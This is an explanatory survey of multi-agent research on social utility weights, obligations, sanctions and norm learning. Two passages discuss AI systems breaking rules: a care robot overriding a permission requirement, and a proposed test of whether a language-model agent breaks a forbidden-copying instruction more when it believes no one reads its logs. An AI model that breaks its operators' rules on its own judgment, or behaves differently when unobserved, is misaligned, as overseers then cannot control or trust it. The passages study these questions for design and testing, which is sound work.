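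The social tendency, which gives others three times as much weight as the agent itself, produced surprising results. Groups with this attitude generally did well across the whole park. But the individual results, which Hogg and Jennings took from one sample agent, were very poor when bulldozers were scarce. They explain that scarce bulldozers are so valuable that agents ask for them despite their concern for others. The others refuse because they would lose too much by lending, so the request only delays the firefighting.

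This explanation is not convincing. An agent that counts its neighbours' losses three times as heavily as its own should ask less often and lend more readily than a balanced agent, so refusals should do more harm among balanced agents. The individual and group results are also hard to reconcile. The park's loss is the sum of six agents' losses, so if all six have the same attitude, the average agent can't do badly while the park does well. The sample agent may have had a difficult region.

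Hogg and Jennings then made 25%, 50% or 75% of the agents selfish. (With six agents, 25% presumably meant one selfish agent in some runs and two in others.) Both selfless and balanced agents lost more land as the share of selfish ones grew, but the selfless agents' losses grew faster. A selfless agent hands over a bulldozer whenever it can, whereas a balanced agent keeps one that it needs more than the borrower does. Hogg and Jennings note that Cesta and colleagues had also found that exploiters harm a group, and more so when resources are scarce.

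In a group of selfless agents, replacing a few with selfish ones reduced the amount of land the park lost, because the selfish agents asked for bulldozers that were sitting idle. As more selfish agents came in, there were fewer lenders and the gain disappeared. This is a weak argument for selfishness, because the selfish agents helped by making their needs known, and balanced agents do that too without refusing to lend.

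### Changing the weights during a fire

An agent with fixed weights may spend time on social calculations while a serious fire spreads, or keep asking neighbours that never help. Hogg and Jennings therefore added a controller above the decision rule. It sets the social weight, chooses which neighbours to ask, and selects whose utilities to include in the sum. It bases these choices on the number of bulldozers the agent has, the wind and other conditions, the fire's risk rating (low, medium or high) and the requests the agent has already made for this fire. The agent can then consider everyone when resources are plentiful, and leave out most of its neighbours to act quickly when resources are short.

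Hogg and Jennings compared agents with the controller to balanced and selfish ones. The controller reduced land loss with one, two or three bulldozers, both for the individual agent and for the park, and in some conditions the individual's improvement was almost 50%. But the controller changes several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from better weights. Hogg and Jennings attribute part of it to shorter calculations and better-chosen requests, which would also benefit an agent whose weights never changed.

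The agents then learned from experience with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent keeps an estimate of how much each option is worth. Each fireboss stored a value for every other fireboss. After a request, it adjusted the value using a reward based on the land that the request would save. The learning rate controlled the size of the adjustment. For example, with a stored value of 10, a reward of 20 and a learning rate of 0.3, the new value would be 13. Another setting, the temperature, controlled exploration, meaning how often an agent asked firebosses with lower values in case they turned out to be helpful.

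Learning reduced land loss further at every level of supply. Faster learning helped most when each agent had only one bulldozer and needed to find a lender quickly. A moderate amount of exploration improved results slightly, but more made them worse, because agents asked distant firebosses whose bulldozers arrived after the fire had spread. A single learner in a group of selfish agents gained little, since no one would lend to it and the most it could learn was to stop asking.

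These agents learned which neighbours to ask and which to include in their sums, but they did not learn how much weight to give others in general. The result may still resemble reciprocity, because a fireboss that leaves an unhelpful neighbour out of its sum gives that neighbour's losses a weight of zero.

### A private record of good conduct

An agent can also take others into account by valuing its own reliability. Glass and Grosz (2003), in *Socially Conscious Decision-Making*, studied this in teams whose members receive tempting outside offers. In one example, a system administrator has agreed to upgrade an operating system, then gets the chance to hear a Nobel Prize winner lecture at the same time. A program on the same team might get a paid request to search the web for someone.

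The SPIRE simulation had 12 agents working together for 52 weeks. Each week had 40 time slots with 10 group tasks in each, and each task was worth between 5 and 100. Agents also received 250 to 350 outside offers a week, which clashed with their tasks and were worth more on average. An agent that accepted an offer defaulted on its task. A capable colleague took over if one was free; otherwise the task went undone. The group shared the loss equally. The defaulter also dropped in a ranking that the scheduler used to assign some of the more valuable tasks.

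Even an agent that cared only about money therefore had some reason to stay. It compared the pay for the task with the value of the offer minus its one-twelfth share of the group's cost. It then estimated its income for the following week with and without the default. It weighted each future week at 80% of the week before, so the total over an indefinite future was four times the following week's income.

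Glass and Grosz added "brownie points", which an agent awards itself for keeping commitments. An agent that turns down an offer gains points equal to the offer's value divided by the task's value. If it defaults, it loses points equal to the task's value squared, divided by the offer's value. With a task worth 40 and an offer worth 80, the agent gains 2 points by staying and loses 20 by leaving. The points are private and have no effect on pay, ranking or reputation.

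Glass and Grosz combine brownie points with income by dividing each figure by the larger of its two possible values and then applying weights. Suppose an agent with 200 points expects a total income of 1,000 if it defaults and 900 if it stays, which gives income scores of 1 and 0.9. It would have 180 points after defaulting and 202 after staying, which gives scores of 0.89 and 1. If the weights add up to 1, the agent defaults when the weight on brownie points is below about 0.48. If it had started with only 40 points, it would default only when that weight was below about 0.16, so a long record of loyalty makes an agent more willing to default once.

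Glass and Grosz averaged 30 runs for each setting. As the weight on brownie points rose, agents defaulted less and the group earned steadily more from its own tasks. But total income, which included the outside offers, peaked at a weight of 0.3 and then fell, although the differences between neighbouring weights were within the margin of error. Some offers were worth more than the task and the group's loss from the default combined, and agents that put a high weight on brownie points turned these down too. Lower rankings also mattered little, because the group had enough work to keep even unreliable agents busy.

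The peak disappeared when the group had fewer tasks. With two tasks in each time slot, total income was about the same for all weights between 0.1 and 0.7, and it appeared highest at a weight of zero. This is probably because most of the 12 agents were then free, so someone could usually replace a defaulter. Glass and Grosz could not explain why results changed so abruptly between weights of 0 and 0.1.

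An intermediate weight gave the highest total income in a busy group. A higher weight is better if a designer mainly wants the backups done and the printers working. The income peak is consistent with the weighted rule, because an agent that defaults pays only a twelfth of the direct cost to the group, so a purely selfish agent defaults too often. Giving some weight to its commitments corrects this, but an agent that gives them too much weight refuses offers that would raise total income.

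Agents that knew the group would dissolve after 52 weeks defaulted nearly three times as often in the last week as agents that didn't know when it would end. A poor ranking can't hurt an agent after the group dissolves. Glass and Grosz recommend designing agents so that they don't know exactly how long their commitment will last.

In these experiments, every agent in a group had the same weights. Glass and Grosz also summarise related work on mixed groups, where less responsible agents shifted part of the cost of their defaults onto the others. The less responsible agents were only slightly better off than the responsible ones, and groups of only irresponsible agents did worse than responsible groups.

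Glass and Grosz tested agents in SPIRE under more varied conditions than Kalenka and Jennings used in their warehouse simulation. They point out that the earlier work did not vary the environment and used policies specific to its domain. But in both SPIRE and Phoenix, the designer sets an agent's concern for others as a number. A language-model agent has no such setting, so observers have to infer its concern for others from its behaviour. A weight that worked well in these simulations is therefore no evidence of how such an agent will act.

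### Preferences that respond to preferences

The electrical engineer Wynn Stirling and his colleagues reject the weighted sum altogether. In *A Praxeology for Rational Negotiation*, Stirling and Moon argue that standard theory lets an agent respond to what others choose but not to what they prefer. They regard adding other agents' interests to an agent's utility as a trick that makes a theory of selfish choice produce unselfish behaviour.

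In *Socially Rational Models for Autonomous Agents*, Archibald, Stirling and Nokleby (2008) developed an alternative in which preferences are conditional. In their example, agent A chooses the model of a car and agent B chooses the colour. A might prefer a convertible to a sedan if B prefers red to green. They require any group preference to emerge from such relations between members, and forbid a welfare function imposed from outside. They show that preferences that combine consistently in this way obey the mathematics of probability, so the joint score for a pair of choices is the score for B's choice multiplied by the score for A's choice given B's.

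Each agent gives every available action two scores, one for how well it achieves the goal and one for how much it uses up resources. Each kind of score adds up to 1 across the available actions. An action is "satisficing", or good enough, if its goal score is at least *q* times its resource score. An agent that wants more room for compromise can lower *q*.

Suppose that, in the warehouse, A's goal score for helping equals the strength of B's preference for help, A's cost scores are 0.6 for helping and 0.4 for refusing, and *q* is 1. If B's preference is 0.7, only helping is good enough (0.7 against 0.6, compared with 0.3 against 0.4 for refusing). If B's preference is 0.5, only refusing is good enough (0.5 against 0.4, compared with 0.5 against 0.6 for helping).

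Archibald and colleagues call this conditional altruism, because A gives way only if B really wants it to. Their claim that ordinary utilities can't express it is overstated, since an agent using the weighted rule also loses its reason to help when it knows that B would gain little. The new scores also don't show how much is at stake, because they always add up to 1. B's preference could be 0.7 whether help would save it five minutes or five hours.

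Archibald and colleagues applied their model to the Ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts any amount, so a selfish proposer offers as little as possible. But in experiments, people tend to offer fair shares and refuse unfair ones.

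One explanation, by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, is inequity aversion, which means that a person's utility falls both when others have more and when others have less. On the shared network link, an inequity-averse agent might subtract β from its payoff for each unit it is ahead and α for each unit it is behind. If B restrains, grabbing is worth 5 − 5β to A and restraint is worth 3, so A restrains when β is above 2/5. If B grabs, restraint is worth −5α and grabbing is worth 1, so A grabs as well. This makes A harder to exploit than an agent with a high social weight, which restrains even when B grabs. But two inequity-averse agents can get stuck grabbing, because their equal payoffs of 1 incur no penalty.

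Archibald and colleagues object that Fehr and Schmidt simply redefine what the players want. In their own version, the proposer has a level of greed τ and the responder a level of indignation δ, both between 0 and 1, and the proposer can make only a high or a low offer. With *q* set to 1, the proposer makes the low offer when τ is greater than 1/(2 − δ), and the responder refuses it when τδ is greater than 1/2. If τ is 0.8, a responder with a δ of 0.3 gets a low offer and accepts it, while one with a δ of 0.7 gets the same offer and refuses it.

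The formulas give an odd result when τ is 0.6 and δ is 0.9. The proposer makes a high offer and the responder refuses it, although the responder's stated preference is to accept if the offer is high. It refuses because its overall score also takes into account the low offer that the proposer might have preferred. Archibald and colleagues attribute the refusal to unreasonable indignation. When they also require an outcome to be good enough for the pair as a whole, no outcome qualifies.

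With different values of τ and δ, the model can produce a high or low offer followed by acceptance or refusal, so its ability to match human play is weak evidence for it. Archibald and colleagues don't claim that it describes how people behave. Like inequity aversion, greed and indignation are assumptions about what the players want.

They also simulated teams searching random networks of 100 points while staying in radio contact. Over 10 networks, teams of five made an average of 40 visits per agent, or about 200 in total. A lone searcher, which used a slower and more thorough method and didn't need to stay in contact, made 111. However, each team member travelled only 17.3 units of distance, compared with 43.5 for the lone searcher. Agents in the middle often stayed in place to relay messages between teammates further out, although nobody had programmed this role.

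However, the designers had programmed a group-wide test that rejected any combination of moves that would break contact, and waiting as a relay was one way to pass it. This seems to conflict with the ban on group preferences imposed from outside. The test also differs from a social weight because it rules out breaking contact whatever the gain, while under the weighted rule a large enough private gain can outweigh any harm to others unless the agent is completely selfless.

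## Obligations that an agent can accept or refuse

A norm can affect an agent's decision as a constraint, like the radio-contact test in the search simulation, or as a negative term in the sum of utilities. It can also be an obligation that the agent knows about and can accept or refuse.

### Constraint, cost or obligation

On the shared network link, a constraint would stop a program from grabbing bandwidth even to send a fire alarm, while a penalty would let it grab bandwidth whenever the gain was larger. If restraint is an obligation, the program stores the rule, including who issued it and when it applies. It can then hold back because it accepts the rule, or grab bandwidth because the issuer has no authority over the link.

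In *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) observe that designers tend either to make prohibited actions unavailable or to give agents rules that they must follow, whether by design or to avoid punishment. The two authors argue that agents should instead be able to reason about norms.

In *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, Castelfranchi (2013) argues that norms not only block choices or change how people evaluate them, but also give people goals that were "not at all in their mind". For example, a warehouse might require robots to report damaged crates. If a robot has never considered reporting a crate, neither removing options nor penalizing silence will make it do so, because it first needs the goal of reporting.

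### From hearing a rule to acting on it

A norm-autonomous agent can recognise a norm, decide whether to adopt it and decide whether to obey it. Suppose agent A is unloading its lorry when a foreman program tells it that nobody may leave a half-empty lorry unattended.

Agent A first has to recognise the rule about lorries as a norm, not a piece of advice or a request for today only, and work out whether it applies to A and to this lorry. In *Autonomous agents with norms*, Dignum (1999) places norms on three levels: private, contract and convention. A's habit of checking every label twice, its deal with B over a trolley and the rule about lorries would plausibly be a private norm, a contract and a convention, respectively. Dignum also uses speech act theory, which treats utterances such as orders and promises as actions, to model how some norms arise.

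Next, A decides whether to adopt the norm. It might refuse because the foreman is in charge of a different loading bay. It might accept because it regards the foreman as a legitimate authority, or because it values a place in the warehouse team more than the time it would lose by following the rule.

If A adopts the norm, it forms a goal of staying with the lorry until the lorry is empty or another agent takes over. This goal can conflict with others. For example, B may ask for help, and A may want to give it because B's gain would exceed the loss to A and C. A then looks for a way to do both, perhaps by asking C to watch the lorry. If there is none, A has to rank the two goals.

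Finally, A decides whether to stay. If it leaves, it breaks a norm that it still accepts, and it may owe the foreman an explanation. Accepting a norm and complying with it are therefore separate decisions. An agent can also comply with a norm it doesn't accept. For example, A might reject the foreman's authority but stay to avoid another argument about fines.

In *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Criado Pacheco designs an agent with separate parts for acquiring norms and for deciding whether to comply with them. The agent's willingness to comply depends on three factors, which she calls interest, expectation and emotion.

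### Which motive goes first

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) proposed a way to settle the conflicts. It adds obligations to the belief-desire-intention model, and BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each is a component with its own if-then rules.

The agent starts with its observations, which no rule can override, and builds a set of conclusions one rule at a time. It may apply a rule if the rule's condition is already in the set and its conclusion doesn't contradict anything there. After each new conclusion, the agent returns to its belief rules to work out what follows. When no more rules apply, a planner looks for actions that will achieve the result.

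A later rule can't contradict an earlier conclusion, so when two components conflict, the one applied first takes priority. The four components can be ordered in 24 ways, but Broersen and colleagues consider only the six orders that start with beliefs, because an agent that puts desires before beliefs is prone to wishful thinking. For example, it may conclude that it will take a long holiday even though it believes it can't get time off work.

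The table applies the six orders to two of their examples. In one, the agent ought to visit its mother-in-law but already plans to attend a conference that weekend. In the other, it wants to smoke in an office where smoking is forbidden.

| Order | Visit or conference? | Smoke in the office? |
|---|---|---|
| **BIOD** | conference | no |
| **BIDO** | conference | yes |
| **BOID** | visit | no |
| **BODI** | visit | no |
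| **BDIO** | conference | yes |
| **BDOI** | visit | yes |

Broersen and colleagues call an agent social if its obligations override its desires, and stable if its earlier intentions override both. The BIOD agent is social and stable, so when its obligation to visit its mother-in-law conflicts with its earlier plans, it doesn't visit her unless it reconsiders those plans. A designer who wants an agent to keep its obligations therefore also has to decide how easily those obligations can disrupt its existing plans.

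In a more complex example, an agent intends to go to a conference and wants a good hotel. It is obliged not to spend too much on the trip, and a secretary has already booked an expensive flight. A BIOD agent first concludes that it is going and that the flight is expensive. It then applies the obligation to limit spending, returns to its beliefs and infers that it needs a cheap hotel. This blocks its desire for a good one. A BIDO agent applies the desire first and ends up in the good hotel, over budget. (For this result to follow from the rules, the agent also has to believe that the flight and the good hotel together cost too much. The published example leaves that belief out, so as written the agent would still add the goal of limiting its spending.)

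Some conflicts can't be resolved by a ranking alone. Broersen and colleagues take a case from earlier work by Dignum and others, in which Al has promised one task to Bob and another to Chris and can't do both. If Al decides not to do Bob's task, he has to tell Bob. Even if the task is trivial, failing to tell Bob would make Al look unreliable. This obligation arises only when Al gives up on the task, so comparing only the two promises would miss it. The full version of BOID therefore works out several complete sets of conclusions and then chooses one.

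Broersen and colleagues list several ways to make that choice, including picking a set at random, but say that all of them have drawbacks and leave the problem to later research. They also wrote a prototype in the programming language Prolog and used it to run their examples. This tests whether the rules give the intended answers, but not whether such agents do well among other agents.

BOID covers only the later part of the process that A went through. Its obligations are rules already in the agent, and the published algorithm doesn't specify how the agent recognises a new norm or decides whether to adopt it. The ranking also doesn't account for how much is at stake, so in a social agent a trivial obligation overrides even the strongest desire. Broersen and colleagues suggest attaching gains and losses to the rules as one possible extension. BOID* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) is a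 later version of the architecture that aims to make explicit how an agent adopts and ranks goals for the future.

Other designers, including Castelfranchi, Dignum and colleagues in *Deliberate Normative Agents* (2000), have added norms to the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. Broersen and colleagues credit that work with supplying a working architecture as well as a theory. *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* compares eight designs, including its own, and finds that six allow an agent to violate a norm. Most of the eight require changes to standard BDI software, which may help explain why these designs are not more widely used.

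### What a sanction is worth

An agent that considers a norm only in terms of the penalty for breaking it can decide with simple arithmetic. Suppose staying with the lorry reduces A's utility by 4 units, the fine for leaving is 10, and the probability that anyone notices is 0.3. The expected fine is 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is less than 4, so A leaves. To make A stay, the warehouse would have to detect more than 40% of violations or raise the fine above 13.3.

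Now suppose A puts an internal weight of 2 on the obligation, so that it counts any violation as a loss of 2 even if nobody notices. Leaving now costs 3 + 2 = 5, and A stays. In general, an agent complies when

*c* < *pF* + *w*,

where *c* is the cost of compliance, *p* the probability of detection, *F* the fine and *w* the internal weight. In this case, any weight above 1 is enough.

A still obeys only if a violation would cost it more than staying. If staying cost 6 instead of 4, A would leave despite the internal weight. It would also leave if it learned that the cameras were broken, because a violation would then cost it only 2. A social BOID agent that wanted to leave would stay in both cases, because it puts its obligations before its desires regardless of the costs.

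The formula also shows how a fine can backfire. Suppose there is no fine and A has an internal weight of 5. A stays, because 5 is more than 4. The warehouse then introduces the fine of 10, and A comes to see leaving as something it can pay for, so its internal weight falls to zero. The expected fine of 3 is less than 4, so A now leaves. Andrighetto and colleagues warned about this effect. A program might react this way if it learned its weight from people, but not if its weight were fixed.

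### When the enforcer has a choice

So far, every violation that someone noticed has led to a fine. But the enforcer may be another agent, D, that must use its own resources to punish violations. If D punishes only a fraction *r* of the violations it notices, A's expected fine falls from 3 to 3*r*. With its internal weight of 2, A then stays only if *r* is greater than 2/3.

D may have little reason to punish. Suppose imposing a fine takes D a minute, worth 1 unit, and the money goes to someone else. If A and D will never meet again, D gains nothing by punishing, and A can work this out in advance and ignore the threat. If they will meet again, punishing can benefit D. Suppose A is otherwise certain to commit another violation, which would lose D 3 units, and a fine now would reduce the chance to 0.5. Punishing then saves D an expected 1.5 units, more than the 1 unit it uses to impose the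 fine. D would also punish if it accepted a norm of its own that required it to, with an internal weight above 1.

D might also have to decide whether to check on A. Suppose a check lowers D's payoff by 1 and always reveals any violation, catching a violation raises D's payoff by 5, and A has no internal weight. If D always checks, A complies and the checks are wasted. If D then stops checking, A starts leaving its lorry, which gives D a reason to check again, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

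In the stable outcome, both agents act unpredictably. A leaves its lorry 20% of the time, so the expected benefit of a check is 0.2 × 5 = 1, equal to its cost. D checks 40% of the time, so the expected fine for leaving the lorry is 0.4 × 10 = 4, equal to A's cost of complying. Neither agent can do better by changing only its own rate.

If the warehouse doubles the fine to 20, D needs to check only 20% of the time to keep A indifferent, but A still leaves 20% of the time because that rate depends only on D's payoffs. Giving A an internal weight of 2 has the same effect, since a check rate of 20% then makes A's expected loss from a violation 0.2 × 10 + 2 = 4. The weight halves D's checks without reducing violations. Only a weight above 4 makes A comply without any checks.

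D can avoid this outcome by committing in advance to a rate of checking. If D announces that it will check 41% of the time and can't change that rate later, A always complies. A designer who controls the enforcer can build in this commitment, but this is harder when the enforcer belongs to someone who benefits from skipping checks.

### Following a rule that one could break

A constraint makes these calculations unnecessary. If the lorry's control system locks A's wheels until the lorry is empty, A will stay whatever the fine is. But the lock, like the metro gate that Andrighetto and colleagues describe, leaves A no decision to make. To follow a norm, an agent must act at least partly because of it, and A stays only because of the lock.

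An agent can be fully reliable and still meet this condition. For example, a social BOID agent that never wants to smoke more than it wants to keep its obligations meets it as long as smoking is among its options, so that it would have smoked if its motives had been different.

Broersen and colleagues argue that an agent must be able to drop some norms to keep others, because norms conflict. They are responding to the objection that a program should never break its rules, just as it should never fail. This is a version of the objection that designers want compliance and don't care whether it counts as following a norm. Broersen and colleagues also cite Dignum's answer that autonomous agents can violate obligations, for instance when a desire is stronger. That answer is less useful because it restates what autonomy means without explaining why a designer should want it.

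In *Think and Do the Right Thing*, Scheutz and Malle describe a robot that cares for a largely immobile person at home. The robot has to keep the person's pain as low as possible and get permission from a remote supervisor before giving any medication. One morning the person is in severe pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot knows the drug would be harmless, but the connection is down and it can't reach the supervisor. It must either give the drug without permission or let the person suffer. If both rules were hard constraints, the robot would have no permissible action.

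Scheutz and Malle consider resolving the robot's conflict with the principle that an agent is only obliged to do what it can do. Since the robot can't get permission, it is no longer obliged to get it, and they suggest that it can then also ignore the ban on giving medication without permission. The second step doesn't follow, because the robot can still obey the ban by doing nothing, and such a ban may exist precisely for times when no supervisor is available. The robot needs a reason to think that relieving the pain matters more than obeying the ban.

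They have started to build a procedure for such cases into their own robot software. Before each action, the robot checks a list of forbidden actions. If the action is on the list, the robot looks for a permitted alternative or a new plan. If it finds neither, it uses a separate moral reasoner, if one is installed, to judge whether refusing would be worse than acting. If so, the robot performs the action but leaves it on the forbidden list, so the exception doesn't become a new rule. Otherwise it abandons the task. The robot also records each step, and can use this record later to explain its actions to the supervisor.

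A designer may find it easier to forbid an outcome, such as a patient becoming dehydrated, than to list every action that could cause it, but the robot then has to work out whether a planned step would lead to that outcome. Scheutz and Malle note that this reasoning might never finish and that they don't yet know how best to limit it. They describe the design but don't test it, so they provide no evidence of how often a robot would make the right exception.

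The care robot example shows that some rules need exceptions, but the robot doesn't have to make them all itself. For foreseeable cases, a designer could write in an exception, such as one for severe pain when the connection is lost, or provide a second supervisor. For other cases, the designer has to compare the harm from an agent that obeys a rule when it shouldn't with the harm from one that wrongly decides to break a good rule. A lock that the agent cannot override makes sense for an action that is almost never justified, such as giving a lethal dose. An obligation that it can refuse makes more sense for the rule about lorries, where an unjustified exception wastes a few minutes and a record of violations may show the warehouse's managers that the rule is badly written.

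Criado Pacheco points out that in an open system, nobody can inspect or set the internal states of agents that others have built. The system's operator therefore can't install a norm as a belief or goal and has to enforce it through the platform. An agent's owner can give it an internal weight of 2, but the operator of a market where the agent trades can only change the detection rate, the fine and the available actions.

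### Rules in a language model's instructions

A language-model agent can receive a rule in the same text instructions as its task. If the software around the model blocks the forbidden action, the rule is a constraint. Otherwise, the model can break the rule, and the agent's designer can't predict when it will by looking up an internal weight or an order of motives.

A test has to put the task in conflict with the rule. Suppose an agent has to repair a customer database by noon, and the fastest method is to copy records, which its instructions forbid. Testers could vary how much the deadline matters and whether the agent believes anyone will read its logs. If violations rise when the deadline matters more or when the agent believes no one will read its logs, the agent is treating the rule much like a penalty to weigh against the benefit of breaking it. If violations stay rare in both conditions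 but increase when a second rule requires a backup copy, the agent looks more like it is weighing one obligation against another.

Such a test also needs runs without the rule, because an agent that doesn't copy records even when allowed to has not shown that it obeys. The agent should be able to report that it can't finish within the rules, so that testers can see whether it abandons the task or breaks the rule. Testers should also check that the agent understood the instruction, since it may break a rule unintentionally if it misreads it.

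## How one agent learns and revises norms

Agent A knew the rule about half-empty lorries because a foreman had told it, but other agents have to learn the rules for themselves. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, list problems that can arise when a group tries to tell a newcomer its rules. Messages may take too much bandwidth, some rules are implicit, agents may lack a common vocabulary, some members may be malicious, and a rule may change later. Designers often assume that these problems won't arise. Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, note that in many normative systems the norms are fixed from the start and newcomers know them immediately.

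### Four changes that count as adaptation

Norm adaptation can change four different things.

| What changes | Example from the warehouse |
|---|---|
| **Belief** about what the norm is | A sees colleagues leave lorries that hold only two or three crates, and concludes that the rule covers only fuller ones. |
| **Acceptance** of the norm | A learns that the foreman runs a different loading bay, and stops regarding the rule as binding. |
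| **Strength** with which the norm binds the agent | A's internal weight on the rule falls from 2 units to 0.5 after a year without a theft. |
| **Content** of the norm itself | The crew agrees that a robot may leave its lorry if it locks the doors. |

Belief, acceptance and strength belong to A, and each can change without the others. Content belongs to the group, so A can't change it alone unless it has the authority. It can, however, propose a new version or start acting differently, and others may follow.

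An observer may not be able to tell these changes apart. Suppose A used to stay with its lorry and now leaves it. A may have misread the rule, rejected it or come to care less about it, or the crew may have relaxed it. A manager could correct a misreading by explaining the rule, but an explanation won't help if A doubts the foreman's authority. A higher fine might work if A cares less about the rule. If the crew has relaxed the rule, A is complying and nothing needs correcting.

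### Advice from a leader

The most direct way to change an agent's belief about a norm is to tell it, as the leader does in Boman and Verhagen's normative advice. Verhagen's 2001 simulation of norm learning aimed to make a system's behaviour predictable while leaving its agents autonomous. *(Social) Norms and Agent-Based Simulation* lists it among the few studies in which agents learn norms by communicating. In most simulations based on simple games, agents learn only from the results of their own actions.

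Verhagen separated an agent's own norms from its picture of the group's norms, and measured both how norms spread and how agents internalised them. In an invented example, a newcomer, N, thinks a robot may leave its lorry for 6 minutes and assumes the group agrees. The leader tells N that the limit is 2 minutes. Each time N hears this, it moves its picture of the group's limit halfway towards 2, then moves its own limit a quarter of the way towards the new picture. After three reminders, N puts the group's limit at 2.5 minutes and its own at about 4.3. If all newcomers have a similar picture of the group's limit, the norm has spread well. But N has internalised only part of it, and may stay away for over 4 minutes when nobody is watching.

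An agent that has just joined a group knows nothing about it, so the designer has to choose what the agent first assumes the group's norms are. Verhagen found that copying the agent's own norms was a better starting point than a random set. This makes sense if members have similar backgrounds, but it could mislead a robot that comes from a warehouse with very different rules.

Learning from advice also depends on the leader knowing the norm and reporting it honestly. If a foreman would announce a 2-minute limit whether or not the crew followed one, the announcement is not evidence of what the crew expects. The announcement may still create a norm if the foreman has the authority to make rules.

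### What a scolding is evidence of

An agent without a teacher can watch how others react. Suppose N sees a robot leave a half-empty lorry and another robot scold it. Beforehand, N put the probability of a norm against leaving at 0.2. It expects a robot that leaves to receive a scolding with probability 0.6 if the norm exists and 0.1 if it doesn't, since robots sometimes scold each other for private reasons. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives N's new belief:

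(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6.

If N sees a second scolding in the same circumstances, it starts from 0.6 and reaches 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04) = 0.9.

The calculation is shorter with odds, which are the probability that the norm exists divided by the probability that it doesn't. N starts with odds of 0.25. A scolding is six times as likely if the norm exists as if it doesn't, so each one multiplies the odds by 6, first to 1.5 and then to 9. N also updates its belief when a robot leaves and nobody reacts. It multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.9, which would lower its initial belief from 0.2 to 0.1.

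N learns very slowly when sanctions are rare. If a robot that leaves is scolded 12% of the time when the norm exists and 10% of the time when it doesn't, each scolding multiplies the odds that the norm exists by only 1.2, and each departure without a scolding lowers them slightly. N would have to watch roughly 1,700 departures to reach a belief of 0.9 that the norm exists.

It can also become confident in a norm that doesn't exist. Suppose there is no norm, but a loader needlessly scolds 40% of the robots that leave, while N still assumes a rate of 10%. N's belief in the norm will tend to rise the longer it watches. More observation won't correct this unless N also revises its assumption about how often robots scold for no good reason.

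### Combining sanctions with conduct

Savarimuthu and colleagues developed a method that learns norms from sanctions. It works poorly in a group where everyone complies, because a learning agent sees no violations and therefore no sanctions. Oren and Meneguzzi's method, first presented in 2013, looks for states that agents always avoid or always bring about. In its simplest form, it works only if nobody breaks the norms.

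Cranefield and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence. Their agents travel through a network of 35 locations, and norms restrict their routes. A norm might forbid a location, require agents to visit it at some point, or forbid going there directly from another location. For each candidate norm, an observer calculates the odds that it exists versus there being no norms.

Suppose two equally good aisles lead from the warehouse gate to the office, and robots choose between them at random. If there is no norm, half of them use aisle 2. If a norm forbids aisle 1 and 99% of robots comply, 99.5% use aisle 2, because half of the remaining 1% choose it by chance. Each observed trip through aisle 2 therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 1.99. Five such trips raise the odds from 0.5 to almost 16.

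Seeing one trip through aisle 1 divides the observer's odds that the norm exists by 100. If another robot scolds the offender, the scolding multiplies those odds by 98 at the rates Cranefield and colleagues chose for their experiments. They assumed that agents notice 99% of violations and sanction 99% of those they notice, with a 1% chance of a scolding for no reason. Together, the violation and the scolding leave the odds almost unchanged, so the observer can see a violation and still believe in the norm.

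The observer can't tell whether the norm forbids aisle 1 or requires aisle 2, since both have the same effect on these trips. The difference matters only if a third aisle opens. A more serious problem is that the observer can infer a norm that doesn't exist. If aisle 1 is longer, robots will avoid it without any norm, but an observer that assumes the aisles are equally attractive will infer one. Cranefield and colleagues gave all routes equal weight and suggested accounting for route costs in later work.

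They tested the method by having the observer treat the 18 most likely candidates as norms, although the scenario had only seven real ones. They measured precision (the percentage of routes generated by the observer that complied with the real norms) and recall (the percentage of compliant routes that the observer still considered acceptable). The table shows the averages after 20 observations.

| Violation rate among observed agents | Precision | Recall |
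|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 96% |
| 30% | 67% | 85% |
| 60% | 62% | 81% |
| 100% | 57% | 74% |

The two older methods did far worse. After 20 observations, the sanction-based method had a recall of about 5% at the lowest violation rate, and the conduct-based method had a recall of zero at every rate. Both inferred so many restrictions that they ruled out nearly every permitted route. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may favour their method because it was designed to detect the types of norms tested.

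A precision of 65% also means that the newcomer would break a norm on about a third of its trips. The conditions were favourable, too, because the observed agents chose their routes by the procedure the observer assumed. It is less clear how much the sanctions helped. Cranefield and colleagues report that sanctions improved precision and lowered recall in the runs with 30% violations, but in their conclusion they say that sanctions substantially improved recall.

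The method also needs a list of every possible norm. Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, replaced the list with a grammar for constructing norms and searched randomly through the norms it can produce. They report that this identified norms effectively in a task with a simulated robot arm. The designer still has to supply the grammar, so the agent can't learn a norm that the grammar can't express.

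### Inferring a norm from what others give up

An observer can infer norms more accurately if it knows what others want as well as what they avoid. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) proposes that people treat both norms and desires as possible causes of an action. If a hungry person walks past free food, a lack of desire is an unlikely explanation, so a norm becomes more plausible.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built agents that reason in this way. The agents live in a simulated world where they eat apples for reward. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, but pollution gradually builds up in the nearby river and slows their growth until an agent cleans it. The world also has territories and three roles (cleaner, farmer and "egalitarian"). Possible norms include bans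 on taking apples from another agent's territory and obligations on farmers to pay cleaners.

The observer assumes that agents usually choose the better action but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. Suppose taking an apple from a neighbour's territory is worth 2 to an agent and walking on is worth 1. Without a norm, the agent walks on 27% of the time. If a norm lowers the value of taking the apple by 3, the agent walks on 88% of the time. Each agent that walks on therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 3.3, and five of them raise the observer's belief in the norm from 0.05 to 0.95. The observer can combine evidence from different agents because it assumes that they all follow the same norms.

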